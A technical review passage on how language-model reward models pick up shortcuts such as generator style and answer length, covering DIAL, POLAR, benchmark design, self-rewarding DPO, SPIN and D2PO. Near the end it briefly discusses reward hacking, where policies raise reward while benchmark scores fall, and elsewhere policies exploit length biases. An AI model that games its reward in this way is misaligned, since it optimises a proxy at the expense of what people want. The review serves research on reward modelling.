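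The best-of-16 results narrow down why the Llama-based reward models failed. These models were the best at picking among Tülu-3-8B-SFT's responses, so they could judge the policy well at the start of training. They may have judged it less well as it changed, or their scores may have been too close together. Close scores would slow PPO but wouldn't affect best-of-16 selection, which depends only on how the responses rank.

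A reward model's base model can also introduce a bias towards certain models' responses that is absent from the training pairs. Malik and colleagues had their reward models rank eight models' responses to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Tülu ranked Tülu's responses higher than reward models built on Llama or Qwen did, and those built on the other families likewise favoured their own family's responses. The bias persisted among reward models trained on the same data. A fixed bonus for Llama-like text would cancel out when comparing responses from one policy, but training could still increase the policy's reward by shifting its style towards Llama's. No experiment has tested whether this happens.

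### Training a reward model to ignore its source

Researchers in domain adaptation try to remove such traces instead of matching them. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) train a reward model called DIAL on labelled pairs from one domain and unlabelled text from another. The model has one output that gives the reward and learns from the labelled pairs in the usual way. A second output, the critic, learns to distinguish the two domains using the model's internal representation of a text. The rest of the model is trained against the critic, so that the representation reveals less about a text's domain.

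The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance $W_1$, which measures how much it would take to reshape one distribution into the other. If $\epsilon_S$ is the reward model's error in the labelled domain and $\epsilon_T$ its error in the new one, then

$$\epsilon_T\le\epsilon_S+\tfrac{K}{2}\,W_1$$

where $K$ limits how quickly the reward can change from one text to a similar one. Training reduces both terms on the right.

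Their domains differ in language, writing quality and type of task rather than in generator, but one experiment comes close. They had Gemma-2-9B-it rewrite pairs of Reddit answers in formal language, trained on the rewritten pairs, and tested on the original human text. The same model had therefore rewritten both answers in every training pair.

| Test on original Reddit answers | Legal advice | Science | Simple explanations |
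|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on rewritten pairs | 71% | 63% | 67% |
| DIAL, with unlabelled originals added | 76% | 65% | 70% |
| Trained on labelled originals | 77% | 67% | 74% |

Training on text rewritten by Gemma lowered scores on human text by 4 to 7 points, and DIAL recovered about half of that loss or more without any labels on the original text. The rewriting may also have removed information that readers had used to judge the answers, which no adaptation could restore.

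Results elsewhere were uneven. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1% when the reward model was trained on English preferences and tested on Korean, Thai and Chinese. When it learned from short arguments and scored whole essays, its rank correlation with the correct scores rose from 0.51 to 0.56. A simpler method did equally well, and training on labelled essays gave a correlation of 0.86.

DIAL would not remove a provenance shortcut from fixed-role pairs, because its critic compares training text with target text, not chosen responses with rejected ones. If every chosen response has headings, the reward model can still learn to score responses by their headings. A critic that compared the chosen and rejected responses in each pair might prevent this, but it would also discourage the model from representing quality, since the responses differ in quality too.

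### Provenance as the training signal

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, take the opposite approach and train a reward model to recognise generators. Their method, POLAR, gives the reward model a prompt, a reference response and a candidate. During pre-training, one model writes the reference $a_1$ and a candidate $a_2$, and a different model writes another candidate $b$. The loss is

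$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,a_1,a_2)-r(x,a_1,b)\big)$$

so the reward model learns to score a candidate higher when it comes from the same generator as the reference. No person or judge has to label anything, which allows training on a very large scale.

The justification uses DPO's equation, which relates the reward to the log-ratio of two policies' probabilities. A reward can therefore measure how far one policy is from another. Dou and colleagues first train the reward model to estimate differences between policies in general, then train it to identify the policy people want.

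People supply that information in a second stage. One policy writes three responses to each prompt, and people rank them. The best becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_1,y_2)-r(x,y_1,y_3)\big)$$

All three responses have the same generator, so recognising it no longer helps.

Dou and colleagues report that POLAR outperforms conventional reward models without this pre-training. Their 7-billion-parameter version predicted preferences with 81.0% accuracy on scientific and technical tasks, compared with 54.8% for a leading existing reward model. On creative writing, the accuracies were 85.5% and 57.9%. Reinforcement learning with POLAR raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score on 20 benchmarks from 47.4% to 56.3%. The comparison with existing reward models does not isolate the effect of pre-training, because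 POLAR also has a reference response to compare candidates with.

POLAR's success shows that a model trained to recognise generators can become a good judge of quality. It does not show that fixed-role pairs are safe, because in those pairs the same generator's style is always preferred. In POLAR's pre-training, a style is preferred only when the reference has it, so the reward model learns to notice style without learning a general preference for any one style.

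It is also unclear whether POLAR learned from style. Two samples from one model are more likely to reach the same conclusion than samples from two different models, so the pre-training rewards attention to content too. Still, a policy trained with POLAR might raise its score by imitating the style of the reference response while getting the content wrong.

### Test pairs from one model

A test that pairs responses from different models can hide the fact that a reward model is relying on which model wrote each response. If model A's response is the preferred one in 80% of the test's pairs with model B, a reward model that always picks A's response will be 80% accurate. JudgeBench, a 2024 benchmark for models that act as judges, avoids this by taking the correct and incorrect answers to each question from the same model. This also limits the effect of a judge's preference for its own style,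 because both answers share the same model's style.

A test that pairs right and wrong answers from the same model can include only questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, so it favours questions that are hard for that model. A judge built on the same model will often be unsure of the answers too, so its low score may reflect a lack of knowledge rather than a fault in its judgement.

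A reward model that is less accurate on same-model test pairs than on mixed-generator pairs may be relying on a shortcut. Razin and colleagues' pool-trained reward model was 76.2% accurate on UltraFeedback pairs but only 58.7% accurate on the Pythia policy's pairs. But the responses in a same-model pair are probably also closer in quality, which can cause a similar drop on its own. Suppose a reward model's errors in judging the difference between two responses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. It will order 84% of pairs correctly when the responses differ by 1 point, and only 60% when they differ by a quarter of a point.

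Unfamiliar text is another possible cause. The reward model trained only on Pythia's pairs is a partial control, since its training data contained no second generator. If UltraFeedback's pairs were simply easier, this model should have scored higher on them, but it scored 63.0% on them and 66.0% on Pythia's pairs. But UltraFeedback's responses were new to it, which would have hidden any advantage from easier pairs.

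Upsets, the pairs where model B beats model A, would make a sharper test. A reward model that relies on which model wrote each response will get every upset wrong, while one that judges quality will still get many right. Because upsets tend to be close contests, they would need to be compared with pairs that A won by equally small margins.

When building the factuality part of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues tried taking the correct response and the three incorrect ones from a single model, and also taking them from a pool of models. They found no clear difference in difficulty, and reward models' scores on the different versions had correlations above 0.85. This is reassuring about pooled tests but not about reward models in general. Any model in the pool could supply accurate or inaccurate responses, so recognising the generator would have helped little.

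How the incorrect responses were produced mattered more. Some were natural mistakes, and others came from models instructed in a system prompt to insert subtle errors. Reward models had more trouble detecting the natural mistakes. The deliberate errors may contain traces of the instruction, or they may be more obvious.

For the part of the benchmark that tests precise instructions, such as ending every sentence with an emoji, Malik and colleagues always took the four responses from one model. Otherwise, a set might include a strong model's excellent answer that missed the constraint and a weak model's poor answer that met it, and it would be unclear which should rank higher. The best reward model in their results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 66.3% on these items and 84.6% on factuality, where guessing gives 25%. The two parts test such different skills that the gap cannot be attributed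 to the number of models that generated the responses.

### Crossing correctness with style

RM-Bench, also from 2024, varies style and correctness independently. In a simplified version with two styles, each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer, each written in both plain and formatted text, which gives four correct-incorrect pairs to compare. A reward model that gives 2 points for correctness and 3 for formatting gets three of them right, for an accuracy of 75%. It always fails the fourth, in which the correct answer is plain and the incorrect one is formatted, so that result shows the model's bias toward formatting more clearly than the average does.

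Malik and colleagues report that RM-Bench uses the same pool of prompts as the original RewardBench, which does not vary style in this way. Their experiments with reward models built on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, again trained for one pass at the same learning rate, show how much results on the two tests can differ.

| Preference data | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu | 78.8%, 78.7% | 66.9%, 67.3% |
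| Tülu and Skywork | 85.9% | 68.4% |
| Skywork | 87.1% | 66.1% |

Training on Skywork data instead of Tülu data raised the RewardBench score by about 8 points and slightly lowered the RM-Bench score. A stylistic shortcut would produce this pattern, because style can help on RewardBench but averages out on RM-Bench. The Skywork collection was also assembled to do well on existing benchmarks, which could also explain why the gain appeared only on RewardBench. The base model matters too. With Tülu data alone, a reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 89.3% on RewardBench and 70.4% on RM-Bench, a wider gap than most of the others.

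Controlling for style did not make RM-Bench a better predictor of policy performance after reinforcement learning. The three Llama-based reward models had the highest RM-Bench scores of all 17, between 70.1% and 71.2%, but the policies trained with them performed worse than those trained with any of the sound Tülu-based reward models.

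## Iterative and self-rewarding training

Iterative training keeps preference pairs on-policy by collecting new ones from the latest model in every round. When both responses in a pair come from that model, training still can't use their source as a shortcut for quality. But the selector influences the data in each round, so a small bias in its choices has more chances to take effect.

### One round of training

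In each round, the current model writes several responses to each prompt, a selector scores them, and the developer keeps a high-scoring response as chosen and a low-scoring one as rejected. DPO on these pairs produces a new model, which writes the responses for the next round and usually also becomes the new reference model.

The selector can be a separate, fixed reward model, but in self-rewarding training the model scores its own responses. Yuan, Pang and colleagues introduced this method in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), using Llama 2 70B. They first fine-tuned the model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer.

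In each round, a separate chat model supplied new prompts. The model in training wrote four responses to each prompt and scored every response three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The responses with the highest and lowest average scores became the chosen and rejected responses in a preference pair. If the two averages were equal, the prompt produced no pair. The first round of DPO used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942.

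| | After imitation only | After one round of DPO | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average answer length on AlpacaEval | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| MT-Bench, multi-turn conversation (out of 10) | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Agreement with human rankings, as a judge | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| GSM8K | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| ARC-Challenge, science questions | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |

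The win rate doubled, but so did the length of the answers, and the win rates are not corrected for length. Scores on mathematics and science questions fell slightly. In a human evaluation on 50 prompts, the preference for the trained models also grew with each round, although the researchers did the rating, without knowing which model had written which answer.

The improvement in judging is limited evidence that the model will rank responses well in the next round, because it was measured on human-written answers from the Open Assistant dataset. During training, the model ranks its own latest responses. It could get better at judging the human-written answers and still miss a growing fault in its own.

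Several later methods were designed to improve the judge. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) has the model also assess its own judgements, then trains it on pairs of better and worse judgements. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the starting model, this method outperformed ordinary self-rewarding training and brought the model's judgements closer to those of people and of stronger models. Others include CREAM, which adds a consistency penalty, and a 2025 method for mathematics that judges a solution step by step.

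### How a selector's bias accumulates

DPO's equation for the best policy shows what happens when the same selector is used repeatedly. If every round reached its optimum and took the previous model as its reference, then after $t$ rounds

$$\pi_t(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{t\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The result is the same as one round with $\beta$ divided by $t$. Each round therefore lowers the effective penalty for moving away from the original model, whether the move is toward good features or superficial ones.

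Suppose a model uses lists in half its answers and lists have no effect on quality, but when only one of two responses has a list, the selector picks that response 70% of the time. With $\beta=1$, each round multiplies the odds of a list by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, so the share of answers with lists rises from 50% to 70%, then 84%, then 93%. At the usual $\beta=0.1$, one round would bring the share close to 100% if trained to the optimum, but real training stops well before that. Separately, a bias also grows within a round when the developer pairs the best of many samples with the worst.

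The lengths in Yuan and colleagues' experiment are consistent with such accumulation. Their scoring instructions, which award a point for comprehensive and well-organised answers, may have contributed. Part of the increase in length may also reflect a real improvement, because longer answers can be better. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports a "length explosion" when training with AI feedback and adds a length control to limit it.

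Answers do not always keep getting longer during self-rewarding training. Yidong Wang, Xin Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran four rounds of self-rewarding training on Llama-3.1-8B as a baseline for their own method. The model's AlpacaEval answers became 42% longer, mostly in the first two rounds. Its answers on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, became 6% shorter over the four rounds.

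The choice of judge affects how much of the gain remains after correcting for length. When Yidong Wang and colleagues replaced the self-judge with AutoJ-13B, a separate judge, the plain AlpacaEval win rate after four rounds was 28.9% instead of 19.7%. The length-controlled win rate was almost the same with either judge, at 19.9% and 19.6%. Between the third and fourth rounds with AutoJ-13B, the plain rate rose by 0.9 points while the length-controlled rate fell by 1.8. The separate judge probably encouraged longer answers.

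One way to stop the standard from drifting is to fix it in advance. Yu and colleagues judged answers about images using checklists that other models wrote before the policy produced any responses. Developers can reuse these checklists unchanged as the policy changes, though a checklist can still reward the wrong things. The checklists also raised Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B's average accuracy as a judge on five public tests from 71.7% to 74.8%.

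### Chosen and rejected responses that grow alike

Repeated training can also reduce the contrast between the two responses in a pair. In the self-rewarding baseline, Yidong Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score the chosen and rejected responses in every round. The gap between the scores shrank to a ninth of its original size, and the trained model's internal representations of the two responses became more similar.

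They argue that this similarity removes the training signal. The DPO gradient depends on how differently a change in the model's parameters affects the log-probabilities of the two responses. With $h_c$ and $h_r$ for the representations of the chosen and rejected responses, they prove that

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big\|\le C\,\|h_c-h_r\|$$

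If the two representations converge while $C$ stays bounded, the left-hand side goes to zero and training stalls. But $C$ depends on the pair, and the proof treats responses as points in a continuous space, while text consists of discrete tokens. Two answers about why ice floats might differ only in whether they call ice "less dense" or "more dense" than water. Their representations could be close, but the preference between them would still be useful.

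Successful training should cause some loss of contrast between responses. In Kim and colleagues' simplified model, where the reward is always correct, the variance of the policy's responses falls by the same fraction as its error. With $\beta=0.1$ and an initial variance of 1, the typical difference between two responses falls to 22% of its original size after one round and 10% after five. The responses become more alike because they are all approaching the best answer. Choosing the best of several samples speeds up learning most when the policy is still far from that answer.

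A real model can also lose variety without getting close to the best answer, so a shrinking gap does not show whether the model is near it. A five-point scale can shrink the gap further once most responses score near the top. In the baseline, the length-controlled win rate rose by 4.6, 3.7, 0.5 and 2.4 points over the four rounds, so progress slowed but did not stop. In the two-round study of off-policy and on-policy data, Llama-3 gained slightly more from its own responses in the second round than in the first.

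### Pairs from different checkpoints

Yidong Wang and colleagues take the chosen and rejected responses from different checkpoints to keep the contrast between them wide. The current model and the initial model each generate seven responses to a prompt, and the current model scores them all. The current model's highest-scoring response is chosen, and the initial model's lowest-scoring response is rejected unless one of the current model's responses scored lower.

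A first DPO run on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more responses. If the best of these scores higher than the chosen response, it becomes the new chosen response. A second DPO run then trains the current model on the improved pairs, and the developer discards the temporary model. Because each round includes two DPO runs, the paper compares two rounds of this method with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding training.

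| Llama-3.1-8B | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, plain | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 8.7% | 6.0% | 6.3% |
| Self-rewarding, four rounds | 19.9% | 19.7% | 8.8% |
| With the initial model's rejected responses, four rounds | 25.7% | 29.1% | 13.4% |
| With the future model's chosen responses as well, two rounds | 27.9% | 29.4% | 14.6% |

Most of the improvement came from the initial model's rejected responses. In the first round of the version that used them, the current and initial models were identical, so the pairs were still same-model pairs, and the length-controlled win rate was only about 1 point above that of ordinary self-rewarding training. The lead grew to 4 points in the second round and 7 in the third, after the current model had diverged from the initial one. The extra candidates may explain part of this, because they make it easier to find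 a very poor response to use as the rejected one.

This design recreates the conditions for a provenance shortcut. The initial model can supply only rejected responses, even when one of its answers scores higher than the current model's best, and the future model can supply only chosen ones. These checkpoints had already diverged in length, although Modarres and colleagues found that two checkpoints may write much alike when separated by small steps of fine-tuning. After one round of the full method, the average length of an AlpacaEval answer had grown from 1,324 to 1,820. A typical answer from the newer model would therefore be longer than one from the initial model even before selection. A bias that the selector introduced in the first round can thus become a difference between generators in the second.

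The results raise some concern about length. Yidong Wang and colleagues ran the full method on five base models that judged their own responses, and on one of those models with each of two outside judges. In four of these seven runs, the second round raised the plain win rate but lowered the length-controlled one. With AutoJ-13B as the judge, the plain rate rose from 31.3% to 35.4% while the length-controlled rate fell from 26.6% to 19.9%.

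Style is unlikely to explain the whole advantage. When Llama-3.1-8B judged its own responses, the method also did slightly better than ordinary self-rewarding training on tests with fixed answers. Its accuracy was 56.3% versus 55.0% on GSM8K, and 54.4% versus at most 51.9% on TruthfulQA. The method also requires the chosen response to score higher than the rejected one, whereas the labels in the fixed-role safety pairs ignored the responses' content. Training a classifier to identify which of the two checkpoints wrote each unselected response would show how strong the cue is.

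### Self-play against reference answers

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN, 2024) labels responses by their source, without a selector to compare them. The chosen response is always a human-written answer from an existing dataset, and the rejected one comes from the latest version of the model. Every pair is therefore a fixed-role pair, and the model generates new rejected responses in each round.

SPIN can work because human and model text differ partly in quality. A model that gives vague or incorrect answers will become more accurate if training makes its text harder to distinguish from good human answers, though it will also copy the humans' harmless habits. SPIN's intended training signal is whether a human or the model wrote the response, so the quality of the reference answers limits how much the model can improve.

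Pan and colleagues' formula for the best DPO policy shows where the process should stop. Let $p$ be the distribution of reference answers. The latest model $\pi_t$ supplies both the rejected responses and the reference policy, so

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

When the model writes exactly like the reference answers, the ratio is 1 for every response and training no longer changes the model. Yuan and colleagues report that SPIN's developers recognised this limit. The method should stop helping before that point if the model's answers become as good as the reference answers but still differ in style. Further training would then change only the style, or make good answers worse.

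The formula also predicts overcorrection. On a logarithmic scale, one fully optimised round multiplies the difference between the model and the reference answers by $1-1/\beta$. With $\beta=1$ the difference disappears, but with $\beta=0.1$ it becomes nine times as large in the opposite direction. In the latter case, if the reference answers contain lists half the time and the model uses them 40% of the time, the next model will use them in about 97% of its answers, and the one after that will almost never use them. Ordinary training stops short of the optimum, which reduces the overcorrection.

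Yidong Wang and colleagues included SPIN among their baselines for Llama-3.1-8B, and the lengths do swing.

| Round | SPIN, length-controlled win rate | SPIN, answer length | Self-rewarding, length-controlled win rate | Self-rewarding, answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8.7% | 1,324 | 8.7% | 1,324 |
| 1 | 5.6% | 1,712 | 13.3% | 1,567 |
| 2 | 7.1% | 1,150 | 17.0% | 1,789 |
| 3 | 5.0% | 1,705 | 17.5% | 1,865 |
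| 4 | 8.9% | 1,404 | 19.9% | 1,882 |

SPIN's answers also alternated between longer and shorter on Arena-Hard, and did so again in a version that used the model's lowest-scoring response as the rejected one. This pattern is consistent with overcorrection, but it could have other causes. After four rounds, SPIN's win rate on AlpacaEval was back at its starting level, while self-rewarding training had more than doubled the win rate.

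These results do not show that SPIN fails in general. The starting model had already learned to imitate answers from the same collection, so the remaining reference answers may have taught it little. That collection included UltraFeedback, so many of the "human" answers came from other models. SPIN may help more when the reference answers are clearly better than the model's own.

### A frozen reward model and a moving policy

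Sampling new pairs does not help much if the selector can no longer rank them. Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) measured this in *D2PO* with four artificial tasks in which a formula gives the correct reward. One task rewards the number of different nouns in a short text. They trained a reward model once on 50,000 pairs, then used it to label new pairs from the policy throughout the policy's training.

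Sampling new responses still gave the policy a higher reward in all four tasks than DPO on the original 50,000 pairs. In one task, the original pairs came from the small model that served as the starting policy, so the number of generators cannot explain that policy's improvement from 0.08 to 0.22 on the task's reward scale.

The reward model's accuracy on the policy's latest pairs generally fell during training, and at some points it was close to 50%, the same as random guessing. The policy had begun producing text that the reward model could not judge. How the generators were paired did not change during this decline, since one model wrote both responses in every new pair.

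D2PO keeps the reward model up to date with a small number of correct labels. It starts from 1,600 labelled pairs, then periodically obtains correct labels for some of the policy's latest pairs, usually those with the closest scores, and retrains the reward model on them. The updated reward model then labels a much larger number of new pairs for DPO. Its accuracy stayed above chance and sometimes improved. It was often more accurate than the original reward model on the same pairs, so the pairs had not simply become impossible to rank.

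On a task that rewards fitting common words into a short text, D2PO needed about 100 new labels to reach a reward that took 300 when the policy learned only from the correct labels. The reduction in labels was less clear for arithmetic. In a more realistic chat test, where a strong public reward model provided the correct labels, updating improved accuracy early in training, but by less than in the artificial tasks.

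Singhal and colleagues also used the policy's implicit reward as the selector. This did worse on three of the four tasks and failed to converge on two of them. They suggest that the policy's labelling errors fed back into its later judgements. Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model is far larger and scores responses by following written instructions, so the failure does not directly apply to it, but errors could feed back in the same way whenever a model learns from its own labels.

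### Updating the responses or only the reference model

An iterative method changes both the data and the reference model in each round, so a gain could come from either. To separate the two effects, Kim and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT for two rounds on UltraFeedback prompts. In the main version, the latest model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the new chosen response was the best among those 16 and the original chosen response. The control updated the reference model between rounds but kept the original pairs.

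The version with improved responses narrowly beat the version that updated only the reference model, winning 52.4% of comparisons after the first round and 54.1% after the second. Each comparison went to the model whose best response, out of eight, received the higher score from a reward model. The same reward model had been used to select the new chosen responses, so its scores probably favoured the version trained on them.

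Accuracy on two other benchmarks fell between the first and second rounds with improved responses, from 76.2% to 68.6% on IFEval and from 80.8% to 77.0% on GSM8K. Kim and colleagues see no consistent evidence of reward hacking, but a rising reward alongside falling scores is a typical warning sign of it. They don't report these scores for the control, so the second round of training might have caused the drop whether or not the responses were improved.

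The experiment also did not test same-model pairs. Only the chosen response changed, while the rejected response still came from UltraFeedback's pool. When the model in training supplied the new chosen response, that response had the model's own style, while the rejected response usually had another model's. This could have introduced a provenance cue along with the better responses. Drawing the rejected response from the same 16 samples as the chosen one would remove that cue.

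### Models that learn from one another

In a same-model loop, the responses come from successive checkpoints of one model. A mixed-model pool may include models that other developers are retraining at the same time, sometimes on text from the same pool. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) analyses systems in which several models repeatedly train on one another's output and people select some of the data.

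Earlier theory considered a single model that learns only from its own responses, and found that human selection brings it closer to what people prefer. With several models, improving one changes the data the others receive, and their changes later affect the first. The paper gives conditions under which the system reaches a stable state, and shows that these interactions can weaken or even reverse the long-term benefit of selection. Its experiments cover simplified models, image generators and language models.

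Same-model pairs avoid this route only if the rest of the training is also isolated from other models. A model that generates all its own preference pairs can still learn from other models through its fine-tuning examples or an outside judge. The analysis also does not compare ways of pairing responses, so it does not directly measure how much a developer would gain by replacing a changing pool of generators with a single one.
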